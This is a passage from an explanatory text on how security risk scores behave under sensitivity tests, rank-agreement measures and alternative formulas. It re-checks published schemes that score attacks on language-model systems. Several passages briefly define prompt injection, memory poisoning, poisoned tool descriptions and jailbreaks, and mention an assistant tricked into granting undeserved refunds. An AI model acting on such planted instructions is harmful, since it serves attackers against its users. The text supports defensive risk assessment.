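Changing one rating at a time misses errors that matter only in combination. To find them, the analyst can assume that each rating might be one step lower, the same or one step higher, with equal chance, and keep the results between 1 and 5. Each attack then has nine equally likely cases. For B, impact and feasibility can each be 3, 4 or 5, so the products are 9, 12, 15, 12, 16, 20, 15, 20 and 25. Four of the nine are 16 or higher.

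In the spreadsheet, each attack gets nine extra columns, one for each combination of changes. `=MIN(5,MAX(1,B2-1))` gives the lowered impact rating, for example. The analyst marks each product of 16 or more with a 1 and adds up the marks. Other cut-offs give the results for the other formulas:

| Attack | Fifth, nearest | Fifth, up | Root | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (script) | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
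| B (email) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| C (refunds) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| D (administrator) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| F (help pages) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| E (flooding) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| A (corrupted model) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

G leads under every formula, and C never ranks above B. But under "fifth, up", B is high in four cases and C in three, a much smaller difference than levels 4 and 3 suggest. When the ratings of both attacks vary, B has the higher product in 44 of the 81 combinations and C in 26, and they tie in 11. None of the one-step changes brought F into the set, but F is high if both of its ratings are one step too low.

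*Advancing Social Life Cycle Assessment*, which rates social risks from 1 to 4, treats the ends of the scale differently. A rating at the top stays or falls with equal chance, so it falls half the time instead of a third of the time. Under "fifth, up", the seven attacks get the same shares as with capping, but under the other formulas they don't. Under "fifth, nearest", for example, G is high in half the cases instead of five out of nine.

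The assumption of equal chances matters more, because it implies that each rating is wrong two times out of three. Suppose instead that each rating should be one step lower with probability p and one step higher with probability p. Under "fifth, up", the probability of being high is then 1 − p for G, (1 − p)² for B, p for C and p² for F.

| p | G | B | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 10% | 1% |
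| 20% | 80% | 64% | 20% | 4% |
| 33% | 67% | 44% | 33% | 11% |

B and C are therefore close only if the ratings are often wrong. If four ratings in five are right, B belongs in the high-risk set and C does not.

A team can estimate p by having several people rate the same attacks separately. Rass (2017), in *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part Three)*, recommends questioning experts individually and anonymously and keeping all their answers, which avoids the pressure of a meeting and the need to agree on one number. If two of five analysts give C an impact of 4 and the other three give it a 3, and all agree on its feasibility, C is high in 40% of the answers. The team can calculate this share without assuming a value for p, but using it as an estimate assumes that the five analysts are a fair sample of informed opinion.

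With only two ratings per attack, the analyst can list every case. Schemes with more inputs usually need a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random input values many times and counts the results. *Identification and prioritization of risks for new entrants in automobile sector* used one for business risks in Pakistan's car industry, such as currency devaluation and high taxes. After 1,300 runs, five risks were high and nine medium, and the study reports a significant difference from the usual matrix of average ratings. This shows that averaging the ratings first affects the result, but not that the simulated list is better, since both start from the same opinions.

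These tests also make the top and bottom of a list look more certain than they are. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) ranked methods on three scores, changed the scores at random, and found that the highest and lowest ranks moved least. But made-up scores, drawn at random from the same values, gave much the same pattern. With those scores, the method at rank 1 moved in 33–36% of trials, those in the middle in 70–78%, and the one at rank 21, the last, in 28–29%. Methods at either end move less often because they can move in only one direction. The paper concludes that such a test is "a sensitivity check, not a confidence procedure".

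Something similar happens to attack A. Under "fifth, up", an attack can be high in the nine-case test only if both of its ratings are at least 3. An attack in any of the other 16 cells of the matrix is "never high", even if the analyst knows very little about it. Only an attack rated 5 on both scales is high in all nine cases.

### Measuring how well two rankings agree

With more than a few attacks, it helps to summarise the agreement between two rankings in a number. Kendall's tau-b does this by comparing every pair of attacks, and it allows for ties. If N is the number of pairs, s the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, r the number they put in opposite orders, and t₁ and t₂ the numbers of pairs that tie in each ranking, then

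tau-b = (s − r) / √((N − t₁)(N − t₂)).

The result is 1 if the rankings agree completely, ties included, and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other.

For example, "fifth, up" gives G and B level 4, C level 3, D, E and F level 2, and A level 1. The mean gives G level 5, B, C and D level 4, and A, E and F level 3. Of the 21 pairs of attacks, four tie under the first rule and six under the second, leaving 17 and 15 untied. Both rules rank the same attack higher in 12 pairs, and no pair changes order. Tau-b is therefore 12 / √(17 × 15) = 0.75.

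The analyst should also compare the high-risk sets directly, by dividing the number of attacks in both sets by the number in at least one. The table compares "fifth, up" with the other four formulas:

| Other formula | Attacks with the same level | Tau-b | Overlap of high-risk sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth, nearest | 6 of 7 | 0.94 | 1 of 2 |
| Min–max | 5 of 7 | 0.85 | 2 of 2 |
| Root | 2 of 7 | 0.94 | 2 of 3 |
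| Mean | 1 of 7 | 0.75 | 2 of 4 |

Min–max scaling changes the ranking more than rounding to the nearest fifth does, as measured by tau-b. But min–max scaling leaves the high-risk set unchanged, while rounding removes B from it. An organization that acts only on levels 4 and 5 should therefore use the overlap between high-risk sets, not tau-b, to compare scoring choices.

Tau-b is also coarse for short lists. Baweja notes that with seven items it moves in steps of about 0.095, and that it understates instability in the middle ranks. In the receiver study the average tau-b was 0.90, yet one design ranged from first place to fifth. Similarly, in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, replacing the ordinary average with a geometric one, which penalises uneven scores, gave a tau of 0.906, but Italy fell from 24th to 29th because it scored 5 in one category and 55 in another. An attack that is severe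 but hard to carry out has the same kind of uneven profile.

Agreement can be much lower in practice. Hospital staff who had rated possible failures in radiotherapy compared two ways of ranking them, by the product of three ratings and by a risk matrix. *Development and clinical implementation of a digital system for risk assessments* reports Spearman rank correlations, which are related to Kendall's, of 0.49 for one type of treatment and 0.81 for another. The product ranked some failures that the matrix rated acceptable above others that the matrix rated critical.

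Two scoring methods can disagree on categories without disagreeing on order. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four scoring systems to 600 flaws in Microsoft products. It measured agreement on categories with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two systems choose the same category with how often they would do so by chance. Kappa was close to zero for every pair of systems, but that alone doesn't show that their rankings differ. Between "fifth, up" and the mean, kappa is −0.05, slightly worse than chance, although the two never put a pair of attacks in opposite orders. The study's rankings are better evidence of disagreement, since they agreed weakly or moderately at best. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four systems. Ties inflated some of the overlaps, since the CVSS top 20 included 198 flaws with the same score.

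Such comparisons are not sensitivity tests, because the systems measure different things. CVSS, for instance, rates how severe a flaw is, while the Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that someone will exploit it within 30 days. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, also found strong disagreement when they applied four systems to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015. They suggest combining systems, but a combined score needs weights, so it requires the same tests as any other formula.

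High agreement doesn't show that either ranking is right, because a team would also need to know which attacks turned out to matter. Podder, Koscinski and Ray (2026), in *CAPE*, come closer to this in a study of 30 open-source applications. The first demonstrably exploitable flaw appeared at rank 3.4 on average with their method and at 16.9 with CVSS. However, the same code analysis seems to be used both to confirm that a flaw is exploitable and to produce much of their score, which favours their method. They also plan to test how far the ranking moves when the weights change.

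### How people read a risk matrix

The effect of a ranking also depends on how readers interpret it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments on this with members of the British public. Participants saw one or two hypothetical flood risks and answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced the likelihood more. Each likelihood category was about five times the one below, as in the UK's National Risk Register.

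The first experiment tested four formats on 1,426 participants: an ordinary matrix with rectangular cells, one with square cells, one whose cells grew towards the high-risk corner, and a short paragraph of text. Average scores were between 7.2 and 7.8 out of 18. Only the matrix with growing cells produced significantly higher scores than the text, and the difference was small.

In the second experiment, 1,273 participants saw the ordinary matrix, the one with growing cells or the text. Half saw the categories labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The categories were explained either in a separate key or on the axes. The labels made by far the largest difference, with the average score rising from 7.6 with the first set to 10.4 with the second. The second set still helped when Sutherland and colleagues left out the questions whose answers people could read straight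 off those labels.

| Format in the second experiment | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix, labels 1 to 5, separate key | 7.60 |
| Ordinary matrix, labels 1 to 625, separate key | 10.32 |
| Text, labels 1 to 625, separate key | 10.91 |
| Growing cells, labels 1 to 625, explanation on the axes | 11.05 |

The first row is the usual design, and the group's summary rounds its result to 7 of 18. Text with the better labels did about as well as the best matrix, so most of the improvement came from telling readers how steep the scale was, and little came from drawing a grid.

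The result may not carry over fully to security teams, because the participants were mostly new to matrices. In the first experiment, the format made no difference to those with experience, although there were few of them. Steep labels are accurate only if the categories rise by a constant factor, which a company can seldom show for feasibility. If the shop printed the new labels and multiplied them, A, E and F would tie at 625, so the shop has to state which numbers its formula uses.

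Colour can also mislead readers. In later experiments, the Cambridge researchers found that people preferred measures that moved a risk from one colour to another, even when a different measure would have helped more. According to the Winton Centre, people who were good with numbers showed this bias most. The conclusions, reprinted in *Color and Risk Evaluation*, describe the evidence as preliminary because the effect did not appear consistently at different levels of impact.

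The shop's list shows how much such a preference could cost. Suppose two equally expensive measures would each lower feasibility by one step, one for G and the other for B. G's product would fall from 20 to 16 and stay at level 4, while B's would fall from 16 to 12 and move to level 3, so only the measure against B would look like progress. On the shop's tenfold scales of loss and probability, however, the measure against G would save €900,000 a year and the one against B €90,000.

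The Winton Centre advises leaving colour out when the aim is to inform, but colour may help when the aim is to make people act at an agreed level. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* takes a middle position, treating the colour bands as aids to a decision instead of clear-cut rules.

### What to put in the report

The results of the tests fit in one table. One column gives the possible ranks of each attack under every rule that never places an attack below another that it equals or exceeds on both ratings. Baweja likewise recommends publishing the sub-scores and a range of ranks instead of a single figure.

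| Attack | Impact, feasibility | Level | High in | Possible ranks | Report as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (script) | 4, 5 | 4 | 6 of 9 | 1–3 | high |
| B (email) | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 of 9 | 2–5 | borderline |
| C (refunds) | 3, 5 | 3 | 3 of 9 | 2–5 | borderline |
| F (help pages) | 3, 3 | 2 | 1 of 9 | 4–7 | borderline |
| E (flooding) | 2, 4 | 2 | 0 of 9 | 4–7 | not high |
| D (administrator) | 5, 2 | 2 | 0 of 9 | 1–6 | severe, separate review |
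| A (corrupted model) | 5, 1 | 1 | 0 of 9 | 2–7 | severe, separate review |

An attack counts here as high if it is high in more than half of the nine cases, and as borderline if it is high in at least one but no more than half. The shop should treat G at once. Checking a borderline attack further often takes less work than treating it. For example, an hour spent finding out how many refunds the assistant could grant in a night may settle C's impact rating. If B and C are still borderline afterwards, the shop can choose between them by the cost of the fix, since their levels are a poor reason to prefer either.

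The feasibility and impact ratings should appear next to the risk level so that other people can redo the calculation. *Reproducing a Security Risk Assessment Using Computer Aided Design* (2025) rebuilt a published assessment by Bolbot and colleagues, who had printed both ratings for their scenarios but had not placed the scenarios on their own matrix. The rebuilt matrix showed one scenario outside the red zone for high risks, which nobody could have noticed from the levels alone.

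A chart of the ranking can also show uncertainty. *Protocols for the development of the guidance on the risk assessment*, a document on pesticides, draws priorities as bars and adds an error bar up to the highest plausible score where there is little evidence. A matrix can show each attack as a rectangle that covers its plausible ratings. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz tried out this format alongside the ordinary one with healthcare professionals.

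A and D need a separate rule because the formula obscures their impact of 5. Even if A's feasibility were rated two steps higher, its product would be only 15, so no plausible correction would move A to the high level. Yet its possible ranks run from 2 to 7, so its place near the bottom depends much more on the use of a product than on the ratings. The shop could require that every attack with an impact of 5, whatever its level, has a named person in charge, a written reason for its feasibility rating, and a date or event that triggers a new rating. For A, that event might be news of a compromised model supplier. The rule adds little work when it covers only two attacks. If half the list had an impact of 5, the team would first have to redefine the top category.

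The team should write down all these rules before anyone rates an attack. Otherwise, a manager who wants to release the assistant next week could round to the nearest fifth and report one high-risk attack, while a security team that wants a larger budget could take the mean and report four. The document should specify the wording of each category, the formula, the rounding rule (including how to round halves), the threshold, and the limit between high and borderline. It should also list the alternative formulas to test, because an analyst who picks them afterwards can choose only those that agree. If the team later has a good reason to change a rule, it can do so and publish the results under both versions.

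## Checking published rankings of attacks on AI systems

Readers can test a published ranking the same way as the shop's list if it comes with the ratings behind it. Five schemes for rating attacks on AI systems include enough detail for at least some of these tests.

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* rates four ways of interfering with medical care through a healthcare assistant built on a language model. *FRAME* ranks attacks on machine-learning systems of any kind. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) scores threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) scores skills, which are add-ons that people write and share to give AI agents new abilities. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) rates 52 threats to language-model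 systems twice, once with CVSS 3.1 and once with the OWASP Risk Rating, a method from a software-security non-profit.

| Scheme | Inputs | Formula | Scale and bands | Top of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* | Likelihood and impact, 1 to 5 | Product | 1 to 25, no bands | Misdiagnosis, 20 |
| *FRAME* | Feasibility and impact from a questionnaire, success rates from published papers | Product of the three, after scaling | 0 to 10, no bands | Evasion of a model that scores reviews, 5.98 |
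| Shen and colleagues | Severity, success rate, persistence, ease | Weighted sum times multipliers | 0 to 10 with a cap; bands at 4, 7 and 9 | Direct prompt injection, 10.0 (the only threat with a printed score) |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five ratings, 0 to 3 | Weighted sum divided by 2.7 | 0 to 10; bands at 4, 7 and 9 | Memory poisoning, 6.65 (category average) |
| Moia and colleagues, CVSS | Eight metrics | CVSS 3.1 formula | 0 to 10; bands at 4, 7 and 9 | Malicious database queries, 8.5 |
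| Moia and colleagues, OWASP | Twelve factors, 0 to 9 | Two averages and a table | Low to critical | Remote code execution, critical |

Prompt injection means feeding a model text that makes it follow the attacker's instructions, as in attack B on the shop. Memory poisoning plants such instructions in an agent's long-term memory, where they affect later tasks.

### Orders that survive a change of formula

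For the healthcare assistant, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* draws an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the steps that lead to it. The easiest path through the tree sets the likelihood of each risk.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
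| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data affects another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Each risk rates at least as high as the one ranked below it on both scales, so adding the ratings or relabelling the categories gives the same order as multiplying them. The number of high-risk entries is less certain, because the study sets no cut-offs. Dividing the product by 5 and rounding to the nearest level gives one high risk, rounding up gives two, and averaging the ratings gives three.

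The study's likelihood rating of 3 for unauthorised procedures is also questionable. It is a balance between the 4 for prompt injection and the 2 or 3 for tampering with the orchestrator, the program that passes tasks between the model and other tools, but the study's own rule is to use the easiest path. If prompt injection alone is enough, the likelihood is 4, and the risk scores 16 and ties for second place. If the attacker needs both steps and tampering rates a 2, the risk scores 8 and comes last.

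Rating by the easiest path also limits how much a fix can lower the score. If the hospital blocked prompt injection completely, an attacker could still intercept traffic between the user and the assistant, which the study rates at 3. The score for misdiagnosis would fall only from 20 to 15.

The scheme for agent skills, called SARS, holds up well when the weights change. Its formula is

SARS = (2H + 1.5D + 1.5U + 2B + 2C) / 2.7,

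where H stands for how easily outside text can redirect the skill, D for the sensitivity of its data, U for how hard its actions are to undo, B for how far the harm spreads, and C for how much danger the skill adds when an agent combines it with others. The weights add up to 9 and each rating goes up to 3, so the highest possible sum is 27, and dividing by 2.7 turns it into 10.

Hossain and colleagues chose the weights by judgement and checked them on two examples, whose scores barely moved under equal weights. Two examples can't show that a ranking is stable, but the paper also prints average ratings for seven categories of malicious skill, which allow a better test:

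| Category | SARS | Equal weights | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 6.65 | 6.59 | 4.54 |
| Command injection | 6.34 | 6.33 | 4.16 |
| Privilege abuse | 6.20 | 6.17 | 4.08 |
| Prompt injection | 5.67 | 5.62 | 3.57 |
| Unsafe file operations | 5.19 | 5.13 | 2.62 |
| Data exposure | 5.11 | 5.07 | 1.84 |
| Supply chain | 5.09 | 5.00 | 2.30 |

The order is the same with equal weights. The rounding rule for the decimal place doesn't matter either, because possible scores are about 0.19 apart and none is close enough to a band edge for rounding to move it across.

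The paper argues that CVSS misses dangers that SARS catches, and gives data exposure and supply chain attacks as examples. But these two categories rank last under both methods, and the rankings differ only in the order of these two (Kendall's tau is 0.90). SARS puts all seven categories in the medium band, while CVSS puts four of them in the low band. Scores for individual skills may differ more than these category averages do. On the project's public leaderboard in May 2026, SARS rated 48 of 1,299 evaluations high or critical, while CVSS 4.0 rated 164 high or critical. A team that reviews only high and critical skills would therefore review fewer with SARS than with CVSS 4.0, although SARS is designed to catch more.

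### Multipliers, a cap and attacks that never succeed

The base score in the scheme by Shen and colleagues is

R = 0.35 × L/7 + 0.30 × S + 0.20 × P + 0.15 × E.

L is the attack's severity on a scale from 1 to 7, and S is the share of attempts that succeed. P is 0.5 for a brief effect, 0.75 for one that lasts a session and 1 for a long-term one. E is 0.33 if only an insider can carry out the attack, 0.66 if it is moderately easy and 1 if it is trivial. The platform multiplies R by 1.20 for attacks that work through the meaning of text, by 1.15 for attacks that chain several tools, and by 1.10 for attacks that are hard to observe. It then multiplies the result by 10 and caps it at 10.

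Direct prompt injection has a base score of 0.300 + 0.255 + 0.150 + 0.150 = 0.855. Without a multiplier, it would score 8.55 and be labeled high. The 1.20 multiplier raises the score to 10.26, the cap lowers it to 10.0, and the label becomes critical.

The paper does not state whether the multipliers compound when an attack qualifies for more than one. If they do, the cap takes effect early:

| Multipliers | Combined factor | Critical from a base score of | Capped at 10 from a base score of |
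|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 1.20 and 1.15 | 1.38 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| All three | 1.52 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

A poisoned tool description that leads an agent through several tools without leaving clear traces would qualify for all three multipliers. Among such attacks, base scores of 0.66 and 1.00 both give a final score of 10.0, so the score can't rank the worst threats against each other. Dividing by the largest possible combined multiplier, 1.518, instead of capping the score would preserve the differences between them. Direct prompt injection would then score 6.8 and count as medium, so the severity bands would have to move too.

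More seriously, the weighted sum can rate an attack as critical even if it never succeeds. For example, an attack might have the highest severity and long-term effects, but only an insider can attempt it and its success rate is 0. Its base score is 0.35 + 0 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.60. With all three multipliers, it scores 9.1 and counts as critical. Multiplying by the success rate instead of adding it would give 0.

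SARS is also a sum, so a skill that no outside text can redirect still scores 7.8 if its other four ratings are at the maximum. A sum is easier to defend here, because a skill's author may be the attacker and write harmful instructions into it from the start.

### Scores that depend on the other attacks

The likelihood score in *FRAME* is based on better evidence than those in the other schemes because it includes success rates measured in published experiments. The system's owner answers questions such as whether the attacker can alter the training data or see the model's output. *FRAME* converts the answers to numbers from 0 to 1 and multiplies those that matter for a given attack. It adds a tiny constant so that a product of zero doesn't cause an error, takes the logarithm, and applies min–max scaling across all attacks on the list. The likelihood is this scaled value times the success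 rate, and the risk is the likelihood times the impact.

Min–max scaling of logarithms is very sensitive to the least feasible attack. The table shows four hypothetical attacks with feasibility products of 0.9, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.

| Feasibility product | Scaled, constant 0.000001 | Scaled, constant 0.001 | Scaled, without the impossible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
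| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

The attack with a product of 0.01 can get a feasibility score of 0.67, 0.35 or 0, depending on the other attacks on the list. The least feasible attack always gets 0, and therefore a risk of 0, however much harm it would do. Fixed limits for the logarithm would solve both problems.

The framework's main example is a model that scores product reviews for an online marketplace, where the attacker poses as a buyer. Two evasion attacks, in which the attacker rewrites reviews until the model ranks them highly, score 5.984 and 5.593. Two attacks that slow the system down score 2.849 and 2.737, and copying the model scores 2.682. One chart in the paper gives the two highest scores to the slowing attacks, but the text and a later chart match the order given here. The evasion attacks score well above the rest, but the last three scores are within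 6% of one another, so a small change in one success rate could reorder them.

The paper then estimates how the ranking would change if the owner retrained the model on examples of the attacks. It multiplies the scores of both evasion attacks by 0.3, the share of attempts that would still succeed. The scores fall to 1.795 and 1.678, and the slowing attacks move to the top. However, the original scores already include the original success rates, so this step counts success twice. The correct factor is 0.3 divided by the original rate. The higher of the two original scores, 5.984, is possible only if that attack's success rate was at least 60% (assuming that it has no physical form), so its corrected score is between 1.8 and 3.0. If the original rate was below 63%, this attack would still rank first after retraining.

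Developers of six systems agreed with the framework's top five attacks for their systems, and three experts rated its overall accuracy at 9 out of 10. But they all judged a finished list, and agreeing with a list is easier than producing one. Asking the experts to rank the attacks before seeing the scores would have been a stronger test.

### The same 52 threats under two methods

The OWASP method averages eight likelihood factors, among them the attacker's motive. Moia and colleagues average four impact factors: the loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability, the last being the ability to trace an action to a person. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to below 6 medium, and from 6 high. A table then gives the label:

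| Impact | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | medium | high | critical |
| Medium | low | medium | high |
| Low | note | low | medium |

CVSS and OWASP give different labels to 23 of the 52 threats. OWASP is higher for 17 of these and lower for 6.

| CVSS label | OWASP label | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Medium | Data leaks through graphics chips |
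| Low | High | Theft of user data; leaking of prompts |
| Medium | High | Reverse engineering of the model; exploiting the system's software dependencies; poisoned training data; poisoned models; fake plugins; prompt injection through copied text; jailbreak through function calls; chat template injection |
| Medium | Critical | Wasting the victim's paid tokens; theft of access keys |
| High | Critical | Exploiting the model's software dependencies; remote code execution; multi-stage exploits; infection spreading between agents |
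| Medium | Low | Inputs that drain computing resources; inferring personal attributes; extracting memorised data; replicating the model |
| High | Medium | Two jailbreaks that use another language model as a helper |

The high-risk set (threats labelled high or critical) contains 15 threats under CVSS and 25 under OWASP, and 13 threats are in both.

Some of the differences arise because the OWASP averages give the four impact scores equal weight. Theft of user data and leaking of prompts each score 6 for confidentiality, 0 for integrity, 0 for availability and 9 for accountability, so most of their impact comes from how hard the attacker is to trace. Without accountability, their average impact falls from 3.75 to 2, and both threats drop from high to medium. Inferring attributes, extracting data and replicating the model each score 9 for confidentiality, the maximum, but their other scores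 are 0, 0 and 1. Their average is 2.5, so a complete loss of confidentiality counts as low impact.

The review also multiplies the two averages and compares the products with the labels. Disrupted search results have a product of 33.1 but are labelled medium, while theft of user data has a product of 24.4 and is labelled high. This happens because the table divides each axis into bands before combining them, and disrupted search results average 5.75 on both axes, just below the cut-off.

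Rounding matters a great deal near those cut-offs. Suppose someone copies the averages into a spreadsheet, rounds them to whole numbers with halves up, and then looks up the labels. Fourteen threats move, all of them upward:

- From medium to critical: disrupted search results and inhibited capabilities.
- From high to critical: poisoned models, malicious database queries and prompt injection through copied text.
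- From medium to high: time-consuming background tasks, poisoned reference documents, both jailbreaks with a helper model, manipulated output metadata, and one optimisation-based jailbreak.
- From low to high: extracting memorised data.
- From low to medium: inferring attributes and replicating the model.

The number of critical threats rises from 6 to 11. Rounding halves to even gives the three threats with an impact of 2.5 a rounded impact of 2. Extracting data then becomes medium, and the other two stay low.

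A single point would also change several labels. For each of the two jailbreaks that use a helper model, the eight likelihood factors add up to 47, an average of 5.875. One more point on any factor would raise the average to 6 and the label to high, which is how CVSS already rates them. Moia and colleagues describe their scores as interpretations that serve as references, which is fair for labels this close to a boundary.

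### Ratings from language models

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, posted in December 2024, Mansour Bahar and Wazan asked whether general scoring methods can tell attacks on language models apart. They collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, and scored them with CVSS, OWASP, DREAD and one other method. DREAD rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability.

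The researchers averaged and rounded ratings from three language-model systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity), and asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong. For example, GPT-4o's first answer was that one type of jailbreak affects only confidentiality, but its answer changed after a leading question about integrity. These models are two years old, so their mistakes are poor evidence of how a current model would perform.

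The ratings hardly varied. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and 53 had a published proof of concept. DREAD's damage rating had a standard deviation of less than 10% of the mean in five of the seven attack types. The study concluded that existing methods are inadequate for these attacks.

This conclusion is stronger than the data support. Attacks of the same type resemble one another, so similar ratings within a type may be correct. Averaging three answers and rounding the result also removes differences. Although single factors vary little, the totals can vary a lot. The CVSS scores of the eight poisoning attacks range from 5.3 (medium) to 9.3 (critical).

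Some of the printed scores also do not follow from the printed ratings. Among the eight jailbreaks that need no access to the model's internals, two have a CVSS score of 7.2, but the CVSS 3.1 formula gives 5.8 for their ratings. A third has a score of 5.4, but the formula gives 3.7. If the ratings are right, the first two should be labeled medium instead of high, and the third should be labeled low instead of medium.

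Later work supports part of the finding. Moia and colleagues assigned CVSS ratings to 52 threats themselves and gave nine different jailbreak threats the same ratings and a score of 7.6. Scores across all 52 threats range from 1.8 to 8.5. Existing methods therefore seem able to distinguish types of attack but not variants of one type, so a team choosing between two jailbreaks needs something else, such as measured success rates.

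The choice of scoring model can matter more than the choice of formula. Hossain and colleagues had four open models score 100 skills, 78 of them malicious. Qwen2.5-32B flagged 95% as vulnerable, with an average SARS score of 5.06, while Mixtral-8x7B flagged 35%, with an average of 1.74. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may agree more closely. Still, scores from different models should not be combined in one ranking unless someone has checked that the models agree on a shared sample. The leaderboard records which model produced each score, so such a check is possible.

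### Estimating probabilities and damage step by step

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, replace ratings with estimates of actual quantities. They developed their method mainly on cyberattacks that people carry out with the help of AI. It has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and method.
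2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at every stage of the attack, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.
5. Have experts estimate how far each quantity would change if a model reached a given score.
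6. Combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation.

Experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval for each quantity. The output is a distribution, which supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance that annual damage exceeds €1 million".

The shop can apply the arithmetic to attack C, the undeserved refunds. Suppose that 2,000 people each try five times a year, the assistant agrees in 20% of cases, the payment system pays out half of those refunds, and the average refund is €100. The expected loss is 2,000 × 5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × €100 = €100,000 a year. If a new AI tool helps people write more persuasive requests and the assistant agrees in 40% of cases, the loss doubles. C's original score stays at 15, because its feasibility rating is already at the maximum of 5.

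The breakdown also shows where a defence would help. Stricter checks in the payment system would reduce the loss proportionally, whether or not the assistant changes. People can check the estimate against what happens. If the shop predicts 1,000 false refunds and finds 40, it knows it must correct one of the inputs, whereas a feasibility rating of 5 is compatible with either number.

These gains come with a lot of uncertainty. Suppose each of the five quantities could be off by a factor of 2 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the combined error is a factor of about 4.7, and the loss lies between €21,000 and €470,000. If one person estimated all five and was consistently too pessimistic or too optimistic, the factor is 32, and the range is about €3,000 to €3.2 million. A simulation that draws each quantity independently would produce only the narrower range. Even that range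 is wider than one of the shop's tenfold impact categories, so the estimate is not necessarily more precise than a rating, but readers can see how imprecise it is.

Using benchmarks to estimate the risk of real attacks adds another source of error. A model that solves test problems may fail against a defended network, or help attackers in ways that the test doesn't measure. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are imperfect measures of capability, and that there is little data on harm from AI to check a risk model against. Few people are expert in both AI and the relevant type of harm, so the group also explores using language models as estimators, after comparing them with human experts. The results could then depend on the choice of model, as they do with SARS.

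The total also covers only the scenarios that the group selects to represent a large part of the possible attacks. An attack that nobody thought of adds nothing to the estimate and does not widen the simulated range.
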